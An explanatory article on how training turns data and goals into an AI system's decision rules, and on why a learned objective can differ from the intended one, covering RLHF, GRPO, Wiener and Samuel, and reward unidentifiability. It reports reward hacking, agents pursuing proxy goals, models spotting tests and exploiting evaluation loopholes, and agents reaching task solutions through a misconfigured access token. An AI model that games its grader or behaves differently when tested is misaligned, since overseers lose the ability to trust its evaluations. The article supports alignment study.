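# How machine learning derives an autonomous system's decision rules from data and goals, and how the learned objective can differ from the intended one

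## Rules written by people and rules learned from data

An autonomous system is a machine that selects its own actions without a person deciding on each one. Examples include driverless cars, game-playing programs, and the language models that now carry out office and programming work. Each follows a decision rule that links what it observes to what it does. Programmers once wrote most such rules by hand. Today the rules usually come from machine learning, in which a training process produces them from data and a stated goal. A learned rule can cover cases that nobody knows how to write down, such as spotting a cyclist in heavy rain. But because nobody chose the rule line by line, people have to find out afterwards what it leads the system to pursue, which is not always what they wanted.

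A programmer can write a rule that makes a self-driving car stop when the light is red. Anyone who reads code can see what the car will do. They can also see which cases the rule leaves out, such as a broken light or a police officer waving traffic through, and add a line for each.

Suppose a developer instead collects thousands of hours of recorded drives, with camera footage and a log of how the human driver used the pedals and steering wheel. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the drivers' actions. The finished car stops at red lights, although no line of its code mentions them. The model uses millions of numbers that no one set by hand to compute when to stop. It may be responding to the red light or to the brake lights of the car in front, since the two mostly come on at the same time in the recordings.

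The developer could also train the system with a score instead of showing it recordings of good driving. The car drives in a simulator that awards points for distance covered and deducts them for collisions and running red lights. Training makes whatever actions lead to high totals more likely.

### From intention to behaviour

Researchers call a system's decision rule its policy. The policy maps what the system observes to what it does, written a = π(o), where o is the observation, a the action and π the policy. All three cars have a policy, whether a person wrote it or training produced it.

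What the designers want the system to achieve is the intended objective, whether or not they have managed to state it. For a driverless car it might be to take passengers where they want to go, safely, legally and without frightening them. Training cannot use that wish directly. It works from a specification, meaning the goal in the form that training actually receives, which might be example behaviour (the recorded drives), a set of tests or a scoring rule. A scoring rule that assigns a number to outcomes or actions is a reward function, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that searches for a policy with a large total reward. For the simulated car the reward function might be:

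R = kilometres covered − 100 × collisions − 10 × red lights run

The grader is whatever scores the system in training and testing. It can be a program (as in the simulator), a person, or a reward model, which is a second model that developers train on human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer.

The formula has no term for where the passengers wanted to go. It uses distance covered as a proxy, a measurable quantity that correlates with the intended objective in training but can diverge from it. A car that circled an empty ring road all night would score very well because it would cover many kilometres without hitting anything.

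The whole route from wish to action is a chain:

intended objective → specification → policy → behaviour

When a programmer writes a rule directly, they turn an intention into a policy in one step. They may make a mistake, but people can read the resulting rule. Training adds a specification between the intention and the policy, so errors can occur both in writing the specification and in learning a policy from it.

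A system can learn the wrong behavior because its designers specified a different goal from the one they intended. The ring-road car is an imaginary example. In a real case, a program trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. The training succeeded in producing a policy that was good at what the score measured.

A mismatch can also arise between specification and policy. The designers state the goal correctly, at least for every situation that comes up in training, but training still produces a system that pursues something else. One example is the car that stops for brake lights. Another is a game agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where the coin had always been, and kept doing so after researchers moved the coin. Describing such cases requires the idea of a learned objective, which is the goal that best explains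 what the trained system does, including in situations unlike its training. The term describes behaviour, and whether the system holds a goal anywhere inside it is a separate and harder question.

Designers need to distinguish a badly stated goal from a wrongly learned one because the two failures show up differently and need different repairs. When the goal is badly stated, the system scores high while visibly behaving wrongly, so an attentive designer may notice during training and rewrite the score. When the score is right but the system has learned a different goal, rewriting the score achieves nothing. The designer may also see nothing wrong during training, since a car that stops for brake lights and a car that stops for red lamps behave alike on every road in the recordings.

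The learned rule and the intended one lead to different behaviour only under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. For a self-driving car, an empty junction at night could be such a situation. Designers therefore test trained systems on new cases before release, but tests may differ from real use in ways that a capable model can detect, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a system that can recognise it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

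### Four kinds of objective

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) encountered some of the same distinctions when defining an AI system. In November 2023 its member countries removed the term "human-defined" from the definition's description of objectives. The definition now covers systems that work "for explicit or implicit objectives" and infer from their input how to generate outputs. This inference includes the building phase, when a model is derived from data. An explanatory memorandum from the OECD (2024) clarifies the new wording. The OECD's web post *What is AI?* sets out the memorandum's four kinds of objective and a single system can have more than one of them.

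A developer can define an objective explicitly and encode it directly, for instance as a function to maximize, like the driving score above. People can read and debate such an objective, but they cannot tell from it what policy the training will produce.

An objective can be implicit in rules. The OECD post's example is the rule that a car must stop at a red light. The designer knows the rule's purpose, such as obeying the law or avoiding accidents, but that purpose is not represented in the system. A car that has only this rule will therefore stop even when stopping would cause an accident.

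An objective may be implicit in training data. The standard example is a language model that learns to imitate human writing, and another is the car that learned from recorded drives. If the recorded drivers habitually sped on empty roads, speeding on empty roads is part of the specification, although no one decided to put it there. According to the OECD post, the engineer may not know which objectives the data contain. A mismatch between intention and specification is therefore harder to find than with a written score, because there is no short formula to check.

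The fourth kind of objective is not fully known in advance. Designers deliberately leave part of it unspecified, and the system learns what people want by interacting with them. For example, a recommender system can gradually refine its model of a user's preferences from that user's feedback.

Current language models learn from both data and scores. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a very large body of text, so the models pick up many objectives from the data. Developers then refine the models using human ratings and tests, which are closer to explicit scores. Bengio and colleagues observe that capability gains increasingly come from this later stage, so more of what these models can do depends on graders that people chose or built.

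People can read some learned rules. Decision-tree learning, which the OECD post counts among the symbolic methods, produces a tree of logical conditions that a person can follow from top to bottom. Rules are hard to read when training stores them as very large collections of numbers, as it does in the most capable systems.

The four kinds describe how a system is given its objective. Identifying the kind is not enough to establish whether the trained policy pursues that objective. A regulator who examined only the driving score could find nothing wrong with it and still miss that the car had learned to pursue something else.

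The OECD post takes a middle position on where a system's objectives come from. One can always trace them back to a human who began the system's development, even when they are implicit, but some systems develop implicit sub-objectives of their own. In 1960, two scientists argued over almost the same question about a machine that played checkers.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, spent some years of his spare time on programs that learn to play checkers (draughts). His paper of July 1959 reported one that could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. It looked a few moves ahead, gave each resulting board position a value, and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always reply so as to make that value as low as possible. The value was a weighted sum:

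V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a measurement of the board, and each weight w sets how much that measurement counts and in which direction. Samuel supplied the rules of the game and a list of measurements that might be relevant to winning. He left most of the weights, including their signs, for the program to learn.

A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move, but following every line of play to its end would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices, so Samuel's program could not aim at winning directly. Samuel substituted intermediate goals, now called proxies, the main one being an advantage in pieces. He saw how important it was to specify this goal correctly. If the programmer reversed the sign of the piece term, the program would play to lose its pieces, and more learning would make it better at losing them instead of correcting the error. He therefore fixed the sign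 himself and described it as in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

A subtler problem arose in positions that were already won. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play eventually leads to a win, so a program that had stored all these positions as winning would have no basis for choosing the direct route over moves that wasted time. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing the value for each further move of look-ahead, so that a near win ranked above a distant one. He noted that several early attempts at machine learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction". Their designers surely wanted the programs to finish the game but had not included that goal in the score.

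Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a December 1959 lecture printed in *Science* the following May, he used IBM's checkers machines as evidence for a general warning. He argued that a machine that adjusts its own weights based on past games, and then defeats its programmer, has escaped that programmer's "completely effective control". His argument does not require the machine to have a will. With this kind of automatic programming, he argued, the designer no longer understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, or what the "real tactical intentions" of its operations may be. The machine also works faster than people can follow, so by the time they understand what it is doing,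 it may be too late to stop it.

Several of Wiener's examples are about badly stated goals. A bottle factory run for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another example is a machine trained for nuclear war. It could not be trained on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would change in the meantime anyway. Its designers would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well learn a policy that won on points at the cost of national survival. This example involves both a proxy and a distribution shift, though those terms were not applied to the problem until decades later.

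People now remember the article for the demand that follows from this. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one "which we really desire". The condition matters because an owner who can watch the bottles pile up and switch off the line can manage with a rough statement of the purpose.

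Samuel disagreed with Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring the occasional malfunction. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle. Wiener had opened his article by stating this proposition and rejecting it. Samuel also made a more careful claim, that the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, as specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

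This is a good answer for the checkers program. Samuel designed the procedure that produced the weights, chose the measurements they applied to, and could print the weights out and look at them. But Wiener's argument did not need the claim that Samuel was answering, because Wiener's factory owner is ruined by getting exactly what he put in. And even when a machine derives an intention by the programmer's rules, the programmer may not know what the intention is or approve of it. A designer can check a short list of weights. Samuel's sentence may also be true of a policy made of billions of numbers, but the designer learns very little from it.

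Two decades later, Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. Commenting on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, he called the later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears behind them largely unjustified. Yet he endorsed one conclusion of the earlier paper, that the dangers of the machine are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The two men were therefore closer on badly stated goals than their quarrel suggests. The quoted description does not fit a system that learned a different goal from the one its designers had correctly stated.

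## How training turns data and a goal into a decision rule

Samuel's checkers program learned by changing the weights in a formula that Samuel had written, and most training still works this way on a far larger scale. A designer chooses the form of the policy, usually a neural network, but doesn't set the values of its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters. A training procedure then searches for parameter values that do well on the specification. The main procedures differ in the specification they use, which may be examples of good behaviour, a numerical score, people's comparisons between outputs, or a program that checks answers.

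Decision-tree learning does such a search on a small scale and produces rules that people can read. Its input could be a table of moments from recorded drives, listing a few measurements for each and whether the driver braked. The algorithm tries every available yes-or-no question about the measurements and keeps the one that best separates braking from not braking. It then splits the table on that question and repeats the search on each part. If the top question were "are the brake lights ahead on?" and no question mentioned the traffic light, an engineer could find the mistake by reading the tree. But the method needs measurements that are meaningful on their own, which single pixels of a camera image are not.

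A neural network policy usually gives a probability π(a | o) to each action a, given the observation o. It first computes a raw score z for each action, known as a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a | o) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Training uses a gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower some quantity. Each parameter is then moved slightly in the direction that improves that quantity, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

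### Imitating demonstrations

Imitation starts from recorded pairs of observations and actions, such as what a driver saw and what the driver did. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise Σ_t log π(a_t | o_t)

Each pair in the sum contributes a gradient that raises the logit of the demonstrated action by 1 minus its current probability and lowers each other action's logit by that action's own probability. Suppose a policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the demonstrator chose A. If the logits themselves are the parameters and the learning rate is 1, A's logit rises by 0.5 and B's falls by 0.5. If the policy already gave A a probability of 0.99, A's logit would rise by only 0.01.

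Language models are first trained to predict the next word, a stage called pre-training. This is imitation on a very large scale. The demonstrations are documents, and each token is the demonstrated action for the text before it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then apply the same formula to a smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), this stage teaches the model to follow instructions and format its responses well.

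Unintended habits in a language model's demonstrations become part of what the formula rewards, just as the speeding in the recorded drives did. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly released language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes faults in training data, much of which came from other language models. In one snapshot, 9.2% of the synthetic examples referred to a "desired oververbosity" level, although no instruction in those examples mentioned one. Training on them would have taught the new model to react to instructions its user never gave, so the team filtered them out. The team found other faults, such as calls to undeclared tools, only after early training runs had produced a model that often invented tool calls.

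Imitation produces a policy without a separate statement of its goal. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) point out in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce expert outputs but does not recover an objective that people could inspect. Recovering one requires inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the expert behaviour.

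### Reinforcing actions that score well

An imitator needs someone to show it the right action, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a score. The policy acts, the grader returns a reward R, and training changes the parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The quantity to raise is J = E[R], the average reward over the policy's own actions. Its gradient is the policy-gradient formula:

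∇J = E[ R × ∇ log π(a | o) ]

The formula can be derived from the average reward for a single decision, which is the sum over actions of π(a | o) × R(a). The parameters affect the probabilities but not the reward for each action, so the gradient is the sum of R(a) × ∇π(a | o). Since ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, this sum is the average of R(a) × ∇ log π(a | o) over the actions the policy takes. Training can therefore estimate the gradient by letting the policy act and multiplying the reward by the direction that would make the chosen action more probable. This requires the grader's score but no information about how the grader produced it. When a task takes many steps, training adds the directions for all the steps and multiplies the total by the final score.

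Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The policy happens to pick A.

- The direction that makes A more probable is +0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's.
- Multiplying by the reward of 1 leaves these numbers as they are.
- With a learning rate of 1, the logits become +0.5 and −0.5.
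- The new probability of A is exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.73.

If the policy had picked B, the reward of 0 would have left the logits and probabilities unchanged. A reward of 2 for A would have moved the logits to +1 and −1 and the probability of picking A to 0.88, while a reward of −1 would have lowered that probability to 0.27.

The step for a reward of 1 is the same as the imitation step when a demonstrator chose A. In effect, reinforcement learning trains the policy to imitate its own actions. A higher positive score makes the step larger, and a negative score reverses it.

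### What the reward leaves behind

After the update, the policy consists of the numbers +0.5 and −0.5. A's reward of 1 can't be recovered from them, because a reward of 10 with a learning rate of 0.1 would have produced the same pair. The reward scales the change that training makes to the policy but is not stored in it. If both actions earned 0 from then on, further training by this formula would leave the preference for A unchanged, because a reward of zero makes every update zero.

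*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues from this mechanism that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of how good each outcome is. In one of its examples, a person presses a button whenever an AI system puts trash in a can. Each press makes trash-collecting actions more likely in similar situations, but does not by itself give the system any goal involving the button. Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" and predicted that trained agents would not primarily pursue reward for its own sake.

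One objection is that training selects for policies that earn high reward, so it should produce policies that seek reward. Turner replied that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Another objection is based on theorems showing that certain algorithms converge on the best possible policy for a given reward function. Turner replied that the theorems' conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

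The claim about the mechanism follows directly from the formula, but the prediction about what agents will pursue is less certain. A policy that chose its actions by predicting the grader's score would also earn reward, and the same updates would strengthen it. Turner acknowledged not having analysed how pre-training a language model changes the starting point. Such a model begins reinforcement learning after training on text that discusses rewards and graders at length, so it may already be able to reason about them, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning.

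In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without building an explicit model of the environment. Agents that plan can differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one such agent, PlaNet, which learns to estimate the current state, predict how actions change it, and predict the reward in each state. At every step PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, and estimates the total reward with its learned reward model. It therefore stores an approximation of its reward function and uses it for every decision, much as Samuel's program used its scoring formula. Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary policy network can come to contain something equivalent.

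### Turning human comparisons into a score

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a score from such judgements. The input is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a prediction:

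P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If one response scores 1 point above another, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 points raises this to 88%. These predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another response's score.

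The reward model then serves as the grader for reinforcement learning. It is most reliable on responses like those people compared, and a policy that drifts far from them may collect high scores that no person would confirm. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. Wiliński and colleagues use the objective in this form:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

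The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence. In the example with A and B, moving A's probability from 0.5 to 0.73 gives a divergence of about 0.11.

Without the penalty, repeated updates would push the probability of A towards 1. The penalty changes the best policy to one that gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the best probability for A is 0.73 when β = 1 and above 0.999 when β = 0.1. The policy also depends on the starting model, so a response that model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

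This relation also allows developers to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives r = β × log(π / π_ref) plus a term that is the same for both responses and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train the policy on the compared pairs themselves:

maximise Σ log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

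Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). DPO is simpler to run, but it leaves no separate reward model to examine. *LoongSage* (2026) describes DPO as one of two directions the field took after early RLHF. The other kept reinforcement learning and replaced the reward model with a program.

### Comparing attempts at tasks a program can check

A program can grade answers to mathematics problems with known solutions or to coding tasks that come with tests. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose this method because every prompt in their data had an unambiguous check. This let them avoid a learned reward model whose noise might dominate the training signal (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026).

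A pass or a fail still leaves open how strongly to reinforce an attempt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, compares each reward with a prediction from a second network. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this network is about as large as the policy itself, which takes a great deal of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids the cost by having the policy attempt the same task several times and comparing the scores within the group:

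A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A_i, the advantage of attempt i, replaces R in the policy-gradient formula. Suppose one of four attempts passes and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If three of the four pass, each success has an advantage of only +0.58 and the one failure has −1.73. A success therefore has three times as much weight in the update when the policy fails three of the four attempts as when it fails only one.

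When all the attempts at a task earn the same reward, comparing them gives no direction for changing the policy. *K2-Horizon* and *Cowork-Gym* (2026) both discard such groups of attempts. The policy therefore learns nothing from a task it never solves.

The *K2-Horizon* team generated between 8 and 128 attempts per task, depending on the domain. Each attempt could include many rounds of reasoning and tool use. Training adjusted the probabilities only of tokens the policy had written, not those its tools returned. It averaged over the length of each attempt so that long ones did not dominate. The team did not use the KL penalty that limits drift in RLHF, so that penalty is optional.

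Every token the policy writes in a successful attempt gets that attempt's advantage, including tokens spent on useless detours. Over many attempts, the credit for detours tends to average out because they also appear in failures, while the credit for anything that reliably leads to a pass remains. During the training of K2-Horizon, a misconfigured access token initially let agents reach private repositories that contained solutions to their tasks. A check of only the final answer would reward a copied solution as much as an original one.

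The reward also has to work on behaviour that the policy already produces. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, warn that when test questions have leaked into a model's earlier training data, spurious rewards can be as effective as true ones. In that case, the reward cannot have taught the model the answers. They removed overlapping material from the data for their own reinforcement learning experiments so that they could measure the reward's effect separately.

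Automatic grading can also rely on a model's judgment instead of an exact test. K2-Horizon's search training used a language model to judge whether a submitted answer matched the correct one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a more unusual arrangement for tasks that are hard to verify. The network that produces the responses also judges them against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. The developers report robust scoring with only a small amount of human annotation. But a grader that shares its parameters with the policy may miss the same errors, and because the grader changes during training, people cannot examine a fixed specification before training starts.

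### Several stages in one model

Language models that now work as agents have usually been trained with several of these procedures. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and program-checked reinforcement learning teaches judgement.

The Allen Institute for AI first trained the base model of Olmo 3 Think to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. It continued training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, then on a set of long documents. It then used SFT on worked reasoning, DPO on pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For the 32-billion-parameter version, Ettinger and colleagues report that the stages through the long documents took about 47 days and the later stages took 9. Most of the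 time therefore went to imitating text, so the rewards adjusted a policy that already had most of its abilities.

Larger projects now often train several specialist models and combine them. Developers pre-trained the biggest K2-Horizon model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued on about 1.9 trillion more carefully selected tokens, which already included records of agents at work. They then used reinforcement learning to train five versions of the model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. They merged the five versions' parameters into one model, tested it, and used a final round of SFT to fix the weaknesses they found.

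DeepSeek-V4's developers trained each specialist with SFT followed by GRPO. They then combined more than ten of them through on-policy distillation. In this procedure a student model writes its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the specialists, which act as teachers:

minimise Σ_i w_i × KL(π ‖ π_i)

Here π is the student, π_i is teacher i and w_i is that teacher's weight. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar final stage with twelve teachers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with two teachers, one trained for agentic tasks and the other for alignment. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), distillation instead comes before a final stage of reinforcement learning that combines reward models, automatic checks and signals of task success.

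Distillation adds a step between intention and behaviour, because the policy from one stage becomes the specification for the next. If a teacher has learned to respond to brake lights instead of red lamps, the student's stated goal is to match that behaviour. The order of the stages can also affect what the final model retains. No single formula describes what such a model was trained to do. Its developers can list the texts, graders and teachers they used, but many different goals could fit that list.

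## Why the same data fit many objectives

Even a complete record of a model's training may not determine its objective, because different goals can produce the same behaviour in every situation the training covered. The clearest mathematical results come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a policy or a record of its actions. These results matter both when developers fit a reward model to human choices and when people try to infer a trained system's goal from its behaviour.

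### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best one available. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, the situations it can be in. The vector R lists the reward for each state. The matrix P_a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π holds them for the actions that the observed policy picks. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The value of each state under the policy is then:

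V = R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …

The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state and for every action a:

P_πV ≥ P_aV

The condition means that no single departure from the policy leads to better states on average. If R is zero everywhere, V is zero too, and the condition holds for any policy. A reward of zero therefore fits a careful driver and a reckless one equally well. Doubling a reward function that fits gives another that fits, and so does adding two that fit. Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions "degeneracy".

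*Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, explains that they added preferences of their own to pick one solution. They favoured reward functions that are zero in most states and under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin. This gives a usable answer, but the analyst chose these preferences, and the data do not support them over others.

The zero reward is also a slightly misleading example because it does not fit every kind of agent, as Kim, Garg and colleagues point out in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent with a softmax policy, for example, chooses at random but favours better actions. With a constant reward it would not favour any action, so if it clearly prefers some actions, its reward cannot be constant. Assuming this kind of agent therefore rules out constant rewards, including zero, but leaves many others.

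### Potential shaping

One large family of solutions comes from a formula that Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), studied as a way to speed up training. Here the reward may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Give every state an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

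If γ = 0.9 and a bridge has a potential of 5 while every other place has a potential of 0, a car that drives onto the bridge earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. Leaving one step later loses 5 points, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the crossing adds nothing in total. Parking on the bridge adds nothing either, because each further step there loses 0.5 points, and over an unlimited future those discounted losses also add up to 4.5.

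The same cancellation happens for any potential. Over a whole run, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, except that of the starting state s₀, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it started, so the ranking of its options stays the same. The new reward function includes a bonus for driving onto bridges, yet a car that maximised it would drive exactly as before. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling may alter which policy is best.

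### What data leave open and what an application can tolerate

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned such observations into a general test. They treat a data source as a function f that takes the true reward function and returns the data it would produce, in unlimited quantity. Two reward functions with the same f are indistinguishable from that source. An application is a function g that takes a reward function and returns whatever the user wants from it, such as the best policy. The application tolerates the ambiguity when, for all pairs of reward functions:

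f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

We can use the test to rank data sources by how much they leave undetermined about the objective. Each source in this table leaves undetermined everything the one above it does, and more.

| Data source | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons between parts of runs | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons between whole runs | Also rewards the agent can never reach, and shaping with an equal potential in all starting states |
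| Recorded runs of a softmax agent | Also all other potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible next states |
| Recorded runs of an optimal agent | Nearly any change that keeps the same actions best in the states it visits |

Mistakes in people's choices can help show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people pick the worse option less often as the gap in score widens, so the rate of such choices shows the size of the gap. A person who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the options. The gaps matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 10 to one person and 1, 9 and 10 to another. Both rank the outcomes identically, but if offered the middle outcome or a coin flip between the other two, which is worth 5.5 on average, the first person should choose the flip and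 the second should choose the middle outcome. Noisy data has this advantage only if people err in just the way the formula assumes, and Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps.

### Where the ambiguity does no harm

Within a fixed environment, it is largely unnecessary to identify the one true reward function. If every candidate recommends the same action, it makes no difference which of them is correct. Skalse and colleagues found that the sources in the table generally carry enough information to compute an optimal policy in that environment. The main exception is perfectly consistent comparisons, for the reason the coin flip illustrates.

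Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise call the ambiguity left by a softmax agent "unproblematic", provided the agent chooses the way the analyst assumes and the learned reward is used in the environment it was learned from, with the same discount factor.

Recorded optimal behaviour usually shows which option is best, but not how the others rank. A commuter who always takes the motorway reveals that it is the best route, but not whether the coast road is better than the city streets. This does not matter to someone who needs only the best route. But reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, and then the ranking of the inferior policies matters too.

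### When the environment changes

Suppose action a leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, while action b always gives a reward of 0.5. One reward function assigns 1 to both states, and another assigns 2 to state 1 and 0 to state 2. Action a has an average reward of 1 under both functions, so an agent with either one chooses a every time. However many of these choices we record, we can't tell which function the agent has.

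Now let the environment change so that a leads to state 2 nine times in ten.

| Reward function | Value of a at even odds | Value of a after the change | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lopsided: 2 and 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.5 |

The agent with the lopsided reward switches to b, while the other keeps choosing a. Likewise, a developer who trained a policy with the flat reward and saw it choose a could not tell from those choices whether it had learned to pursue that reward or the lopsided one.

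The two values after the change can differ by any amount. A reward of 6 in state 1 and −4 in state 2 also makes action a worth 1 at even odds, but −3 after the change. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the probabilities change, for any set of action values, some reward function produces those values and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. In a grid world that Skalse and Abate describe, two reward functions both favour moving right while the ground is slippery and each step may veer diagonally. Once the ground is firm, one favours moving right and the other left.

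Even a tiny change in the odds is enough for the theorem. If they move only from 50:50 to 49:51, a reward of 31 in state 1 and −29 in state 2 lowers the value of a from 1 to 0.4, and the agent switches. But few people would think such a reward likely, and the theorem's main limit is that it concerns the worst case among all reward functions. Skalse and Abate observe that if the true reward is probably simple, and the learning method looks for simple rewards, then good results may be probable even if they can't be guaranteed. The theorem also relies on varying the reward according to where an action happens to lead, which is impossible when the reward depends only on the state and the action.

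Changing the discount factor also causes a problem, because potential shaping cancels out only when the discount factor equals the γ in its formula. With a discount factor of 0.5, the car would gain 4.5 points on entering the bridge and lose only 2.5 on leaving it one step later. The same bonus, which had no effect before, would now lead the car to seek out bridges.

Different data can remove some of these ambiguities. Asking the agent to compare state 1 with state 2 directly would distinguish the two rewards, since the flat one makes it indifferent, and so would watching it act under the new odds. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who can design the environments needs only a few of them to recover an optimal agent's reward function, except for its units, as with dollars and cents. No experiment on such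 an agent can rule out the zero reward either. The proof assumes that the observer can choose any transition probabilities, which real observers can rarely do. Someone testing a driverless car can build new junctions in a simulator but cannot try every kind of road and traffic.

### Goals and errors of reasoning

Amin and Singh's result assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. Without that assumption, a chess player who loses could be trying to win but playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an observer who must infer both the goal and the errors. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes the agent's biases. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π when p(R) = π.

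Many absurd pairs pass this test:

- A planner that produces π whatever the reward is, together with a reward of zero.
- A planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. On this account the agent never errs.
- A planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward function. On this account the agent gets everything wrong.

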